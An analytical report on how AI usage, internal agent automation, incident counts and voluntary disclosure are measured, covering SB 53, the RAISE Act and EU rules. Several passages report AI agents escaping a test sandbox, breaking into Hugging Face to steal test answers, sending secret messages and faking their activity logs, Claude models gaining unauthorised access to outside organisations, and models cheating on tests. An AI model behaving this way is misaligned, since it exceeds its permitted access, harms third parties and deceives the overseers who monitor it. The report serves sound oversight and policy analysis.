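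Codex could have an even larger effect. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, OpenAI's study of the product by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, reports that the number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. Inside OpenAI, Codex largely replaced ChatGPT for business use, and there were signs of a similar shift at other organisations. OpenAI also found that people were more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT produce an output or perform a task at work as outside it. If much of this work moves to Codex, the ChatGPT data will show a fall in delegation to AI even as total delegation rises.

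In Anthropic's June edition, a classifier rated how far Claude made its own decisions on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, than in chat and Cowork, its tool for longer office tasks. About two-thirds of the difference arose because people delegated more in Claude Code when they wanted the same kind of output. For blog posts, the median chat or Cowork conversation took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had one human prompt. People who move from chat to Claude Code hand over more control, and a data series that covers only chat would miss that change.

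When a series combines several products, its average changes with the mix of products. In a study of 207,049 research sessions, data analysis made up 33.7% of sessions in Claude and 48.1% in Claude Code (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026)). If Claude Code's share of sessions grew, data analysis would appear to become more popular even if its share stayed the same in each product. Publishing figures for each product separately, as Anthropic has begun to do for some of them, lets readers distinguish changes in the product mix from changes in how people use each product.

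Each developer also sees only its own customers. If casual users leave Claude for a cheaper rival, professionals will make up a larger share of Claude's remaining users. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, can be used without leaving any record with a developer. This makes them a blind spot, particularly for tracking misuse, much as vape shops are for sales data from shop scanners. If Anthropic and OpenAI ban abusive users and they switch to models they run themselves, both companies' figures will show misuse falling while the total amount stays the same.

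### What a business survey measures

The US Census Bureau asks a sample of American businesses whether they use AI. Its survey is independent of developers' records, so it can include firms that use any company's product or run a model privately. But the survey counts firms, while developers count conversations or messages, so one figure can easily rise while the other falls.

| What happens | Developer's usage data | Business survey |
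|---|---|---|
| A firm that already uses AI doubles its use | Rise | No change |
| A firm switches from one developer to another | Fall at one, rise at the other | No change |
| A firm starts using AI by running an open-weight model privately | No change | Rise |
| Staff use personal accounts without telling their employer | Rise | No change |

The survey is the better source on how widely AI has spread through the economy. It covers little of what people ask for or how much they delegate, which the developers' data describe in detail. The survey's flat adoption figures and a steep rise in messages could both be accurate if existing users were using AI more.

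The developers' customers also differ greatly from the wider workforce. Anthropic found that about 30% of its survey respondents worked in computing and mathematical occupations, compared with 4% of workers in official American employment statistics. Only 12% of the respondents were women. Weighting the answers to match the workforce would correct the mix of jobs, but a lawyer who uses Claude often enough to enter the survey may still have different views from one who never uses it.

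### AI at work inside the laboratories

No business survey covers what AI agents do inside the companies that build them, where staff may use unreleased models. This gap matters for tracking risk because AI that speeds up AI research could shorten the time available to find and fix safety problems. Anthropic and OpenAI both report very rapid growth in their use of agents. By August 2026, interactive AI agents at Anthropic worked six hours for every hour worked by employees, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday.

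Anthropic counted interactive agents and compared them with its employees, while OpenAI counted agents used by its research organisation, so these ratios do not show that Anthropic was twice as automated. An hour of an agent's time also may not produce an hour's worth of useful work.

Spending figures are also hard to interpret. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at customer prices, 62% more than in September. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, the rise can reflect more activity, a move to more expensive models, or changes in how the models and their software behave.

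### How OpenAI estimated a 46% success rate

Success rates come closer to measuring what agents contribute. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimated that agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks they were given in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Task lengths are estimates of how long a person would need.

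A September report with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), describes an earlier version of the method. An AI classifier working as an agent looked for evidence of whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, and its chart of success rates also omitted points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. The September report counted tasks as successful even if a person had intervened, which happened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The November comparison used an updated method and counted only unaided successes, so the two sets of figures do not form a single series.

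Leaving out uncertain outcomes can greatly change the measured success rate. Suppose agents receive 100 tasks and the classifier finds 30 successes, 35 failures and 35 cases it cannot judge. The success rate among the 65 clear cases is 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 65%. If failures became harder to recognise as agents wrote more convincing reports of their work, the published rate would rise even if the work did not improve.

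OpenAI warns that the overall success rate also depends on the mix of tasks. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems and 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users. The combined rate would have been 30% if researchers had delegated nine coding tasks for every monitoring task, and 47% if they had delegated three for every two. Most of a rise like the reported one could therefore come from researchers learning what to delegate. Changes in the mix could also lower the rate, because people tend to give harder work to an assistant as it becomes more capable.

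OpenAI could remove much of this uncertainty by applying each month's success rates to a fixed mix of tasks. It already sorts its agents' work with a detailed list of research activities from Epoch AI, where Ho (2026), in *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D*, proposed a new way to track the automation of AI research. A full outside check would need more:

- a random sample of task logs from both March and October, including those with uncertain outcomes, for outsiders to judge by hand;
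- the classifier's instructions and the dates of any changes to them;
- a set of old tasks that outsiders could give to both the March and October agents.

Outsiders could use the logs to check whether the classifier was right, and the repeated tasks to check whether the agents had improved. They could work under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the error rates.

Anthropic's closest equivalent is a different measure, the share of the company's AI research and development work that Claude leads. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reported that this share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude "leads" a task if it completes most of the work from a broad request under human supervision. Anthropic weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings, so a new version of Claude could change both the work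 and how the company scores it.

In an outside assessment of Anthropic, METR measured results and found that the company's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration, but the assessment was not a controlled experiment, so other changes at the company could have contributed.

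METR has also tested an approach that needs no company records. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave both groups eight hours to make a model-training program run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

Because everyone did the same task, changes in what people chose to delegate could not affect the result. Repeating the experiment with each new model would produce trend data that does not come from developers. But the pilot covered only one task, and outsiders can normally test only the models they can obtain. Such experiments also cannot measure how much a laboratory's own staff use AI.

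### Reports on internal use

OpenAI has said the law should require it and other companies to publicly track their progress towards self-improving AI. For now it publishes these figures by choice, and the November report gave no date for the next update.

Existing rules focus on risk. SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI all require frontier developers to plan for and report on the risks of internal use. A proposed common standard would let a company satisfy all three with one report. The company would write it whenever it deployed a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and would have to argue why doing so was safe. The report would examine the means, motive and opportunity for AI systems to act harmfully on their own and for insiders to misuse them.

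Such a report could reveal a dangerous model before the public knew it existed. Anthropic used Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it publicly. But a description of safeguards and remaining risks need not include the share of research that AI performs or how often agents succeed. To make the reports useful for tracking trends, regulators would have to specify a few such measures, require them at regular intervals, and have companies calculate figures using both the old and new methods whenever a method changed.

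## Reports of AI incidents

Incident reports record occasions when something went wrong, whereas usage figures describe everyday activity that is mostly harmless. Yearly counts of incident reports are the hardest measure of risk to interpret, even though they seem the most direct. They depend on how many events happen, how many of those the developers notice, and how many of the noticed ones they report. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring such reports, but California has yet to publish a count. Nearly everything the public knows about incidents so far came from companies that chose to disclose it, from victims, or from journalists.

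### How a count can double while events decline

For incidents, the reporting ratio, k, is itself a product of two shares. If d is the share of events that developers notice and r is the share of noticed events that they report, then

R = c × d × r × X

where X is the true number of events and c is coverage, as before. Suppose that the system covers every developer, so c is 1, and that developers install better monitoring between the first year and the second.

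| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events, X | 100 | 80 | −20% |
| Share noticed, d | 20% | 50% | +150% |
| Share of noticed events reported, r | 50% | 50% | none |
| Reports, R | 10 | 20 | +100% |

The number of reported incidents can double even though incidents have become rarer. It could also fall while incidents became more common, if AI systems got better at hiding what they had done.

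In July 2026, after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into another company's systems, Anthropic searched its own past cybersecurity tests. It found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations, according to the California State Assembly's legislative briefing *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). The search added these incidents to the public record without any change in how Claude behaved.

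Trends are also hard to detect from small numbers of reports. If a state receives four reports a year on average and incidents occur independently, it will receive fewer than two or more than six in about one year in five by chance alone. A rise from three reports to six would therefore be weak evidence of any real change. The number of AI agents at work is also growing quickly, so incidents could increase even if each hour of agent work became safer.

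### What the state laws count

The three state laws define a "critical safety incident" identically. It can take four forms:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage;
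- the developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The first three require actual harm, so the theft of a model's weights would not trigger a report until somebody was hurt. Arnold and Llerena object that governments would learn little they didn't already know from a law limited to mass casualties and huge losses. They would require reports of model theft and loss of control even when no harm follows.

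Under California's SB 53, a developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

California's statute, reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires an incident report to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer does not have to state how it found the incident or how long that took. The reports would therefore not show whether detection had changed, or how much AI activity the incidents occurred in.

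The reports are exempt from California's public records law, but Cal OES and the Attorney General may pass them to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce an anonymised, aggregated summary each year.

That summary could mislead anyone looking for a trend, because it will cover the incidents Cal OES has reviewed since the last summary, whenever they took place. Older incidents found in a retrospective search like Anthropic's would look like a burst of new ones. Members of the public can also submit reports through the Cal OES portal. Staff must review reports from developers but may choose whether to review those from the public, so the total could change with the office's workload.

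Cal OES can also designate a federal rule as equivalent to California's. A developer that follows the federal rule then complies with the state's, even if the federal rule does not require reports to California. If developers chose this option, the state's count of incidents could fall to almost nothing while the same incidents appeared in federal records.

### Duties in Europe and proposals in Congress

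Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track and document serious incidents and report them to the European AI Office without undue delay. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. It does not require 50 victims or $1 billion in damage.

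The EU's Code of Practice, which developers may sign to help show that they comply, adds deadlines for a first report: two days for serious disruption of infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. The European Commission has also published a reporting template. Under the Code, a developer should describe the chain of events, the model's part in it, the root cause, and any related near misses it has detected. Near misses are more frequent than disasters, so a yearly count of them would vary less by chance, which makes them useful for tracking trends. The AI Office receives these reports in confidence. Arnold and Llerena note that the Act lets the Commission share information with countries outside the EU that have signed confidentiality agreements.

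Chinese rules cover a much wider range of incidents. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) lists measures that require generative AI providers to inform the authorities promptly when they detect illegal content or misuse. A Chinese total would mostly count incidents other than loss of control, so comparing it with California's would be pointless.

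US federal law does not require companies to report AI incidents. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman from Texas, proposed a bill in June 2026 that would require companies to report breaches to the Commerce Department within seven days, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face’s CEO wants AI firms forced to disclose agent hacks*. Two further bipartisan bills on powerful AI systems followed on 23 July. By September, Congress had passed no law defining an incident or assigning responsibility for investigating one. The White House was preparing its own AI framework, but the version it showed to companies in early August contained no process for public incident reporting, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

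### Testing the definition on the Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face runs a widely used platform for sharing AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026 it disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, but it did not know whose model the agent used. On 21 July OpenAI said that its own agents had broken in, and that they were built on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model.

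OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to an isolated environment. The models got out, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers, though no human had told them to. The Assembly's briefing dates the attack to 9–13 July and cites Hugging Face's count of about 17,600 separate actions.

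On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing that the case had not met SB 53's reporting threshold. The law's first three categories of incident do not apply, since nobody was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. It is harder to tell whether the fourth applies. Arnold and Llerena examined its conditions one by one in July.

1. *Did the models use deceptive techniques against OpenAI?* Perhaps. They had bypassed restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers, but the public did not yet know whether they had tried to conceal it.
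2. *Did this happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour?* Arguably yes. OpenAI had designed the evaluation to elicit hacking inside a closed environment and had not planned for an attack on a real company.
3. *Did it demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk?* This is the most difficult condition to satisfy, because the financial loss was limited and the link to mass injury is remote.

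All of the conditions must hold at once, so Arnold and Llerena concluded that the law arguably did not require a report. They also pointed out that the duty to report is circular, because it begins only if the developer already knows whether the model was deceptive and how much risk the incident revealed, which it often can't know until someone has investigated.

Evidence on the first condition came later, in late August, when the evaluator METR reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Faking logs is much closer to deception than leaving a test environment is. The third condition remains open to dispute. Cal OES has defended the narrow trigger, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

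Some official and press accounts of the law omit the fourth category. The Assembly's briefing for the hearing mentions only deaths, injuries and damage above $1 billion. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* does the same and adds that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. If Arnold and Llerena are right that the exclusion covers only tests designed to elicit deception, KQED's reading of it is too broad. If legislators and reporters differ on what the law covers, developers may too, and r will then vary from company to company.

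The date of discovery is also uncertain. A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, and staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. If the 27 June alert counts as discovering the incident, a 15-day deadline would have expired on 12 July, during the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI discovered the incident only when it connected the break-in with its own test, the deadline would have fallen in early August. The number of incidents discovered in a given period therefore depends on which date the developer uses.

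The number of incidents depends on the counting rule. Anthropic's three incidents involved three organisations. If each affected organisation counts as a separate incident, the OpenAI case would be at least three, although most people refer to it as one. OpenAI's agents also got into an environment belonging to a Modal Labs customer and an account on another online service.

### What the public has learned so far

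At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked Snow whether the state's portal had received any reports. He said that Cal OES was working with OpenAI and Anthropic and that OpenAI's case had not met the threshold, but he did not answer yes or no, according to the transcript published by CalMatters. Snow also said that the summer's incidents had come to light through voluntary public disclosure, not a legal obligation. The portal may have received no reports in its first seven months, and outsiders have no way to check.

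| Incident | How the public found out |
|---|---|
| Agents that hijacked a German website in May | Reuters linked them to OpenAI in September |
| An unreleased OpenAI model that left its test environment and posted to GitHub | OpenAI, 20 July |
| The break-in at Hugging Face, 9–13 July | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI, 21 July |
| Claude models' access to three organisations | Anthropic, 30 July, after searching its old tests |
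| Unauthorised access by a Meta system | Meta, by 10 August |

At least one of these incidents happened two months before the first disclosure, but all of them became public within about seven weeks, which could make them look like a sudden wave. The publicity around Hugging Face also gave other companies a reason to look for similar cases and disclose them, so both d and r probably rose that summer.

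At the time of a KQED report in late July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed failures to contain a model. The lack of disclosures from Google DeepMind, xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers could mean that they had no such failures, missed them, or kept them private. Ranking developers by reported incidents would penalise those that looked hardest and disclosed most.

### The case against a broad duty

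The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose founders include OpenAI and Anthropic, argued in May 2026 that broad reporting triggers discourage companies from sharing information voluntarily. In UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026), Laseter made a similar argument after the breach. He wants policy to maximise rapid disclosure and joint repair, and warns that badly designed rules could leave government and industry knowing less about new kinds of failure.

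The worry is reasonable, because a company that must report every suspicious event has a motive to investigate fewer of them, and its lawyers may prefer a two-line statement to a frank account. Voluntary disclosure produced far more detail in 2026 than SB 53 would have. Bauer-Kahan said at the hearing that the companies' disclosures were probably more helpful than anything the state would get under the law.

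But the details came slowly and unevenly. Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that Hugging Face published a 23-page account of the attack in late July, while OpenAI offered seven bullet points. OpenAI's full technical report followed on 26 August but still left some matters undisclosed. OpenAI spoke about the breach only after the victim had, and the public learned of the German website from a news agency.

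These events show that voluntary disclosure misses serious cases. Because no American developer was under a broad duty to report incidents, they can't show whether such a duty would discourage sharing. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

Arnold and Llerena suggest ways to widen the duty without provoking the reaction the Forum fears. Companies could send a simple notice first and a full report once they have dealt with the incident, and could combine less urgent events into periodic, anonymised reports. Legislators would also have to set minimum requirements for risk assessments, because a company could otherwise avoid having anything to report by assessing less. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, likewise concludes that California still needs to ensure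 that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

A broad trigger is also better for tracking a trend. A rule such as "report every case in which a model gains access to a system without permission" leaves less to the developer's judgement than one that depends on deception and catastrophic risk. It would also produce more reports, so chance would affect the yearly total less. The trigger would have to stay the same for several years, or Cal OES would have to recount old reports under each new definition.

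### News databases, misuse reports and outside evaluators

Volunteers and researchers have built public databases of AI incidents, mostly from news stories. The AI Incident Database accepts public submissions, which editors check, and the OECD's monitor uses software to find incidents in the world's press. An early survey in CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* found only two organisations actively collecting reports from citizens.

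AI incident databases can be compiled without developers' cooperation, but their contents depend on what journalists find interesting. Journalists are likely to cover a chatbot that insults a customer, but they cannot cover a failure inside a laboratory unless someone reveals it. The count will also rise if newspapers assign more reporters to AI. Recent months tend to show too few incidents because some incidents come to light late. A database compiled in August 2026 would have had no entry linking OpenAI to the German website, so May would have appeared safer than it was.

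Definitions of an incident also differ. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies of safety-critical industries, leaves out security incidents in which outsiders compromise an AI system, whereas the state laws list unauthorised access to a model's weights as their first category. Even if reported honestly, counts based on these definitions could move in opposite directions.

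AI developers publish misuse reports describing users they caught running scams, influence campaigns or cyberattacks. These reports offer details that no outsider could obtain, but each company decides which cases to include. A longer report may reflect more misuse, better detection or a decision to disclose more.

AI companies also see only part of some misuse. An Anthropic employee told the August hearing that attackers now break an attack into small steps, give the simpler ones to open-weight models, and return to a frontier model to finish. Anthropic would see only the last part, which might look harmless by itself.

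Outside evaluators can uncover more detail about a single incident than any database contains, if the developer cooperates. OpenAI gave METR and another research group, Redwood Research, access to evidence about the Hugging Face attack. They found that around 1,200 agents had discovered the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. But OpenAI limited them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. At the company's request, they also agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how effectively it had investigated. Their reports are therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but they reveal almost nothing about d, the share of such events that OpenAI notices.

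Developers or evaluators could run the same tests on each new model, as METR could with its fixed research task, so that growth in the number of agents or better detection would not distort the trend. METR has reported that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. A rate from such tests would be a guide to real incidents only if models behaved the same way outside them.

This work relies on developers' staff being willing to talk to evaluators. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust", saying an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The Associated Press story *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests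 before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but he said talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The public evidence doesn't show which account is right. A company can have legitimate confidentiality rules and still apply them in a way that discourages frankness. The researchers wrote that they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had already made people less willing to disagree openly about safety. If so, evaluators may hear about fewer problems, and a decline in reported incidents at OpenAI would be weaker evidence that safety had improved. SB 53 protects employees who report potential violations to the authorities, but much of what an evaluator needs to know, including most near misses, doesn't involve a violation.

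## What firms disclose when disclosure is voluntary

Most of what the public knows about AI training, use and incidents comes from companies that chose to publish it. Many firms stay silent and suffer few consequences. This runs contrary to a well-known argument in economics that no law is needed to make firms disclose, because those with good figures will publish them and outsiders will assume the worst about the rest. The set of firms that disclose also varies from year to year, so a published average can change even if no individual firm's figures do.

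### Why silence should unravel

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981. It assumes that disclosure costs nothing, that outsiders can check what a firm discloses, and that they read silence as bad news. Suppose five firms have risks of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, with 5 the worst. Outsiders know there is one firm at each level but not which firm is at which level, so they assign every silent firm the average risk of the silent group.

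1. If all five stay silent, outsiders put each of them at 3. Firms 1 and 2 look worse than they are, so they disclose.
2. The three silent firms now average 4, so firm 3 discloses.
3. The last two average 4.5, so firm 4 discloses.
4. Only firm 5 is left, and outsiders can infer its risk from its silence.

If this "unravelling" worked, a legal duty to report would add nothing. It is more likely when outsiders are choosing between firms, because customers and investors can reward one firm for a good figure. A regulator may respond to the same figure with stricter rules for everyone, which is why the two firms in the game described by Coglianese and colleagues protect each other by staying silent.

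### Where the argument breaks down

Disclosure usually harms a firm somewhat, if only because competitors can learn from it. Suppose the harm is equivalent to looking 1.25 points riskier. Firms 1 and 2 still disclose, and outsiders rate the other three at 4. Firm 3 would look only one point safer by disclosing, so it stays silent along with firms 4 and 5. If the harm later falls to 0.75 points, firm 3 discloses too. The average published risk then rises from 1.5 to 2, an increase of a third, although no firm has become riskier.

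Outsiders may also be unable to tell whether a silent firm has anything to disclose. Suppose disclosure is free again, but there are five more firms with the same range of risks that have never measured them. Firms 1, 2 and 3 of the original five disclose, but the average risk among the silent firms is only 3.4, because most of them are firms that haven't measured their risks. Firms 4 and 5 therefore look safer than they are if they stay silent. This gives a firm that expects a bad result a reason not to measure. An oil company can do this by not looking for methane leaks, but an AI developer can hardly avoid knowing roughly how much compute it used.

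Finally, audiences may not penalise firms for withholding information. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory test of this. One player learned a secret number and chose whether to reveal it to another player, who had to guess it. The first player earned more if the guess was high, and the second earned more if it was accurate. Players revealed high numbers and withheld low ones. Many guessers were not sceptical enough when a number was withheld, and the players who withheld numbers had, on average, correctly predicted what the guessers would guess.

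The guessers' mistake depended on a lack of repeated feedback. People who regularly find out what silent firms were hiding can learn to distrust silence. Satellites can provide this feedback on methane emissions, but outsiders may never find out how much compute an AI company used for a particular model.

### How open AI developers are

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have measured AI developers' openness since 2023 with the Foundation Model Transparency Index. A foundation model is a large AI model that companies can adapt to many tasks. The researchers score each company on 100 indicators, with one point for each that its disclosures satisfy. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) used 34 indicators on the resources that went into a model, 30 on the model and its release, and 36 on its use and effects.

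Two researchers score each indicator separately and then settle any disagreements, which arose in about 11% of cases in 2025. Each company sees its draft score and can correct or add information. This step raised the average score in 2025 by almost ten points.

The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. No 2026 edition seems to have appeared, and the project's website (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025) lists the December 2025 edition as current.

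| Topic | Average share of points, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Properties of the training data | 15% |
| Usage data | 25% |
| Compute | 26% |
| Impact after release | 29% |
| Risks | 32% |
| Capabilities | 40% |
| Release of the model | 69% |
| Safeguards for products built on the model | 75% |

Compute and usage, two of the quantities most useful for tracking AI risk, are among the topics that companies most often withhold. Only IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, disclosed the compute used in their final training runs. Developers were most secretive about the models that, by outside estimates, had used the most compute. No company gave detailed statistics on how much people used its main model.

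As in the laboratory, companies were more willing to publish favourable information. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results with the model.

Companies that withhold information mostly say that disclosing it could hurt their business. Google argued that exact compute figures, combined with other details, could reveal its methods to competitors. Wan and colleagues add that copyright lawsuits discourage developers from describing their training data. Some companies also lack the data. IBM and Writer said they know little about how people use their models, because business customers run them. The 2025 index gives a company the point if it says it doesn't have the information and names who does, which helps outsiders tell missing data from withheld data.

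Openness also seems to depend on who a company's customers are. The three highest scorers, IBM (95), Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66), all sell mainly to businesses. Business customers take on some of a model's risks when they build on it, so they have more reason to ask questions. The five companies in the index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one.

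### How much of the fall is real

The 17-point fall between 2024 and 2025 may not reflect a collapse in openness, because the researchers changed the companies, the indicators and the way they collected information. Averaging the scores of only those companies that appear in every year being compared removes the effect of changing the companies.

| Average score | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
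| All companies scored that year | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| The nine scored in both 2024 and 2025 | – | 55 | 49 |
| The six scored in all three years | 36 | 54 | 43 |

Among the nine companies scored in both years, the average fell by only six points. About two-thirds of the headline fall therefore came from the change in which companies were scored. The four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged about 21, while the five companies that dropped out had averaged about 63 the year before. Among the nine, IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while Meta lost 29 and Mistral 37.

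The newcomers entered because the researchers stopped scoring only companies that volunteered reports. In 2024 they contacted 19 companies and scored the 14 that submitted reports. In 2025 they contacted 23, and only seven submitted reports. One company that declined did not regard itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. The researchers used public information to compile reports for six important companies that had not submitted any. The seven volunteers averaged 54, so an index limited to volunteers would have fallen by only four points even though participation halved.

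Companies whose reports the researchers compiled scored about half as much as companies that submitted their own. The gap was much smaller on six indicators that outsiders could check from public material alone, where the first group scored 3.5 points and the second 4.6. The companies that did not submit reports are therefore probably less open, but the method exaggerates the difference.

The indicators also became stricter. Nine of the 100 stayed the same, 36 were adapted from old ones and 55 were new. A company could once earn a point by describing several of its model's capabilities in general terms, but now it must list those it specifically trained the model to have. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) had said that later editions would adjust the indicators as AI changed. Scoring companies on both the old and new lists for one year would have shown how much of the remaining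 fall came from the stricter standard.

The best evidence of a real decline in disclosure is information that companies used to publish and then withheld. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed that it had used 6 × 10^23 operations to train its model, and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider. Neither company gave the equivalent information for its 2025 model. These cases show that some disclosure stopped, but not how much of the six-point fall resulted from this.

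The rise from 2023 to 2024 also needs careful interpretation. The indicators did not change, but in 2024 companies could submit information they had never published, and on average they did so for about 17 indicators. That information became public, so disclosure did increase, but largely because researchers asked for it.

### Methane figures from volunteers

The transparency index measures only whether companies publish information. Companies that join the Oil and Gas Methane Partnership 2.0 (OGMP 2.0), run by the UN Environment Programme, volunteer their emission figures. They set a target for cutting methane, report every year and agree to improve their data. According to OGMP 2.0 (2026), they have three years to reach its "Gold Standard" for the sites they operate and five for ventures that other companies operate.

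For a Level 5 report, the most demanding kind, a company adds up emissions from individual sources such as valves and tanks, then reconciles the total with data for the whole site. This addresses the main weakness of American methane reports, in which totals built up from components missed the largest leaks. OGMP 2.0's *Measurement-based methane reporting is scaling across the global oil and gas sector* forecasts that Level 5 reports will cover nearly a third of the world's oil and gas by 2030.

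Membership in OGMP 2.0 more than doubled in five years to 153 companies, according to Oil Review Middle East, and has since passed 160. Gulf Times reported in *QatarEnergy earns coveted methane reporting status* (2026) that QatarEnergy, a state-owned member, reached the Gold Standard with its 2025 data. OGMP 2.0 says its members produce about 45% of the world's oil and gas.

That share includes production from ventures that members do not operate. EDF reports that 135 of the 153 members submitted data for 2024, and that the sites they operated produced 26% of the world's oil and gas, up from 20% in 2023 and 16% in 2022. Coverage grew by more than half in two years.

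Reported methane from these sites rose by 57% in 2024, while their production rose by 29%, so emissions per unit of production increased by about 22%. EDF infers that newer members emit more methane per unit than existing members. If the existing members' figures had not changed, the newcomers' emissions per unit would have been almost twice as high as theirs. The same pattern appears in the five-firm example when firm 3 joins firms 1 and 2. Most members also improved their measurements that year, which may have raised the reporting ratio, k, by detecting emissions that older methods had missed.

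The 57% rise is a poor measure of the trend in the industry's emissions. Measuring that trend would again require a fixed group of companies and a period measured with both the old and new methods.

According to ABC Color's *ONU* (2026), 69% of the emissions that members report are now based on measurements. This percentage can rise faster than the share of sites measured. Suppose a company estimates that its two sites emit 50 tonnes each, then measures one and finds 100 tonnes. It has measured half its sites, but 67% of its reported emissions (100 of 150 tonnes) are now based on measurements. The total also excludes leaks that nobody has found.

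OGMP 2.0 (2026) also lets a company keep the Gold Standard with gaps in its data if it made reasonable efforts to get figures from a venture, failed, and explained why. Without this exception, a company could lose its status because of one uncooperative partner, which could give it a reason to leave. But anyone adding up members' emissions needs to know which ventures are missing from the data.

Companies with more than half of world production remain outside OGMP 2.0. The International Energy Agency's *No sign that global energy-related methane emissions fell in 2025* reports that company pledges of near-zero methane, which include a broader group than OGMP 2.0 members, now cover more than half of world production, but less than 10% is covered by company pledges alone. Companies mostly seem to make these pledges where governments have made commitments too. If OGMP 2.0 membership follows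 the same pattern, voluntary reporting will supply the least data from countries where the law requires little. Reporting can be patchy in rich countries as well. Only 21% of Australia's oil and gas industry met the highest reporting standard, according to The Queenslander's *Gas industry urged to pull ’emergency brake’ on warming* (2026).

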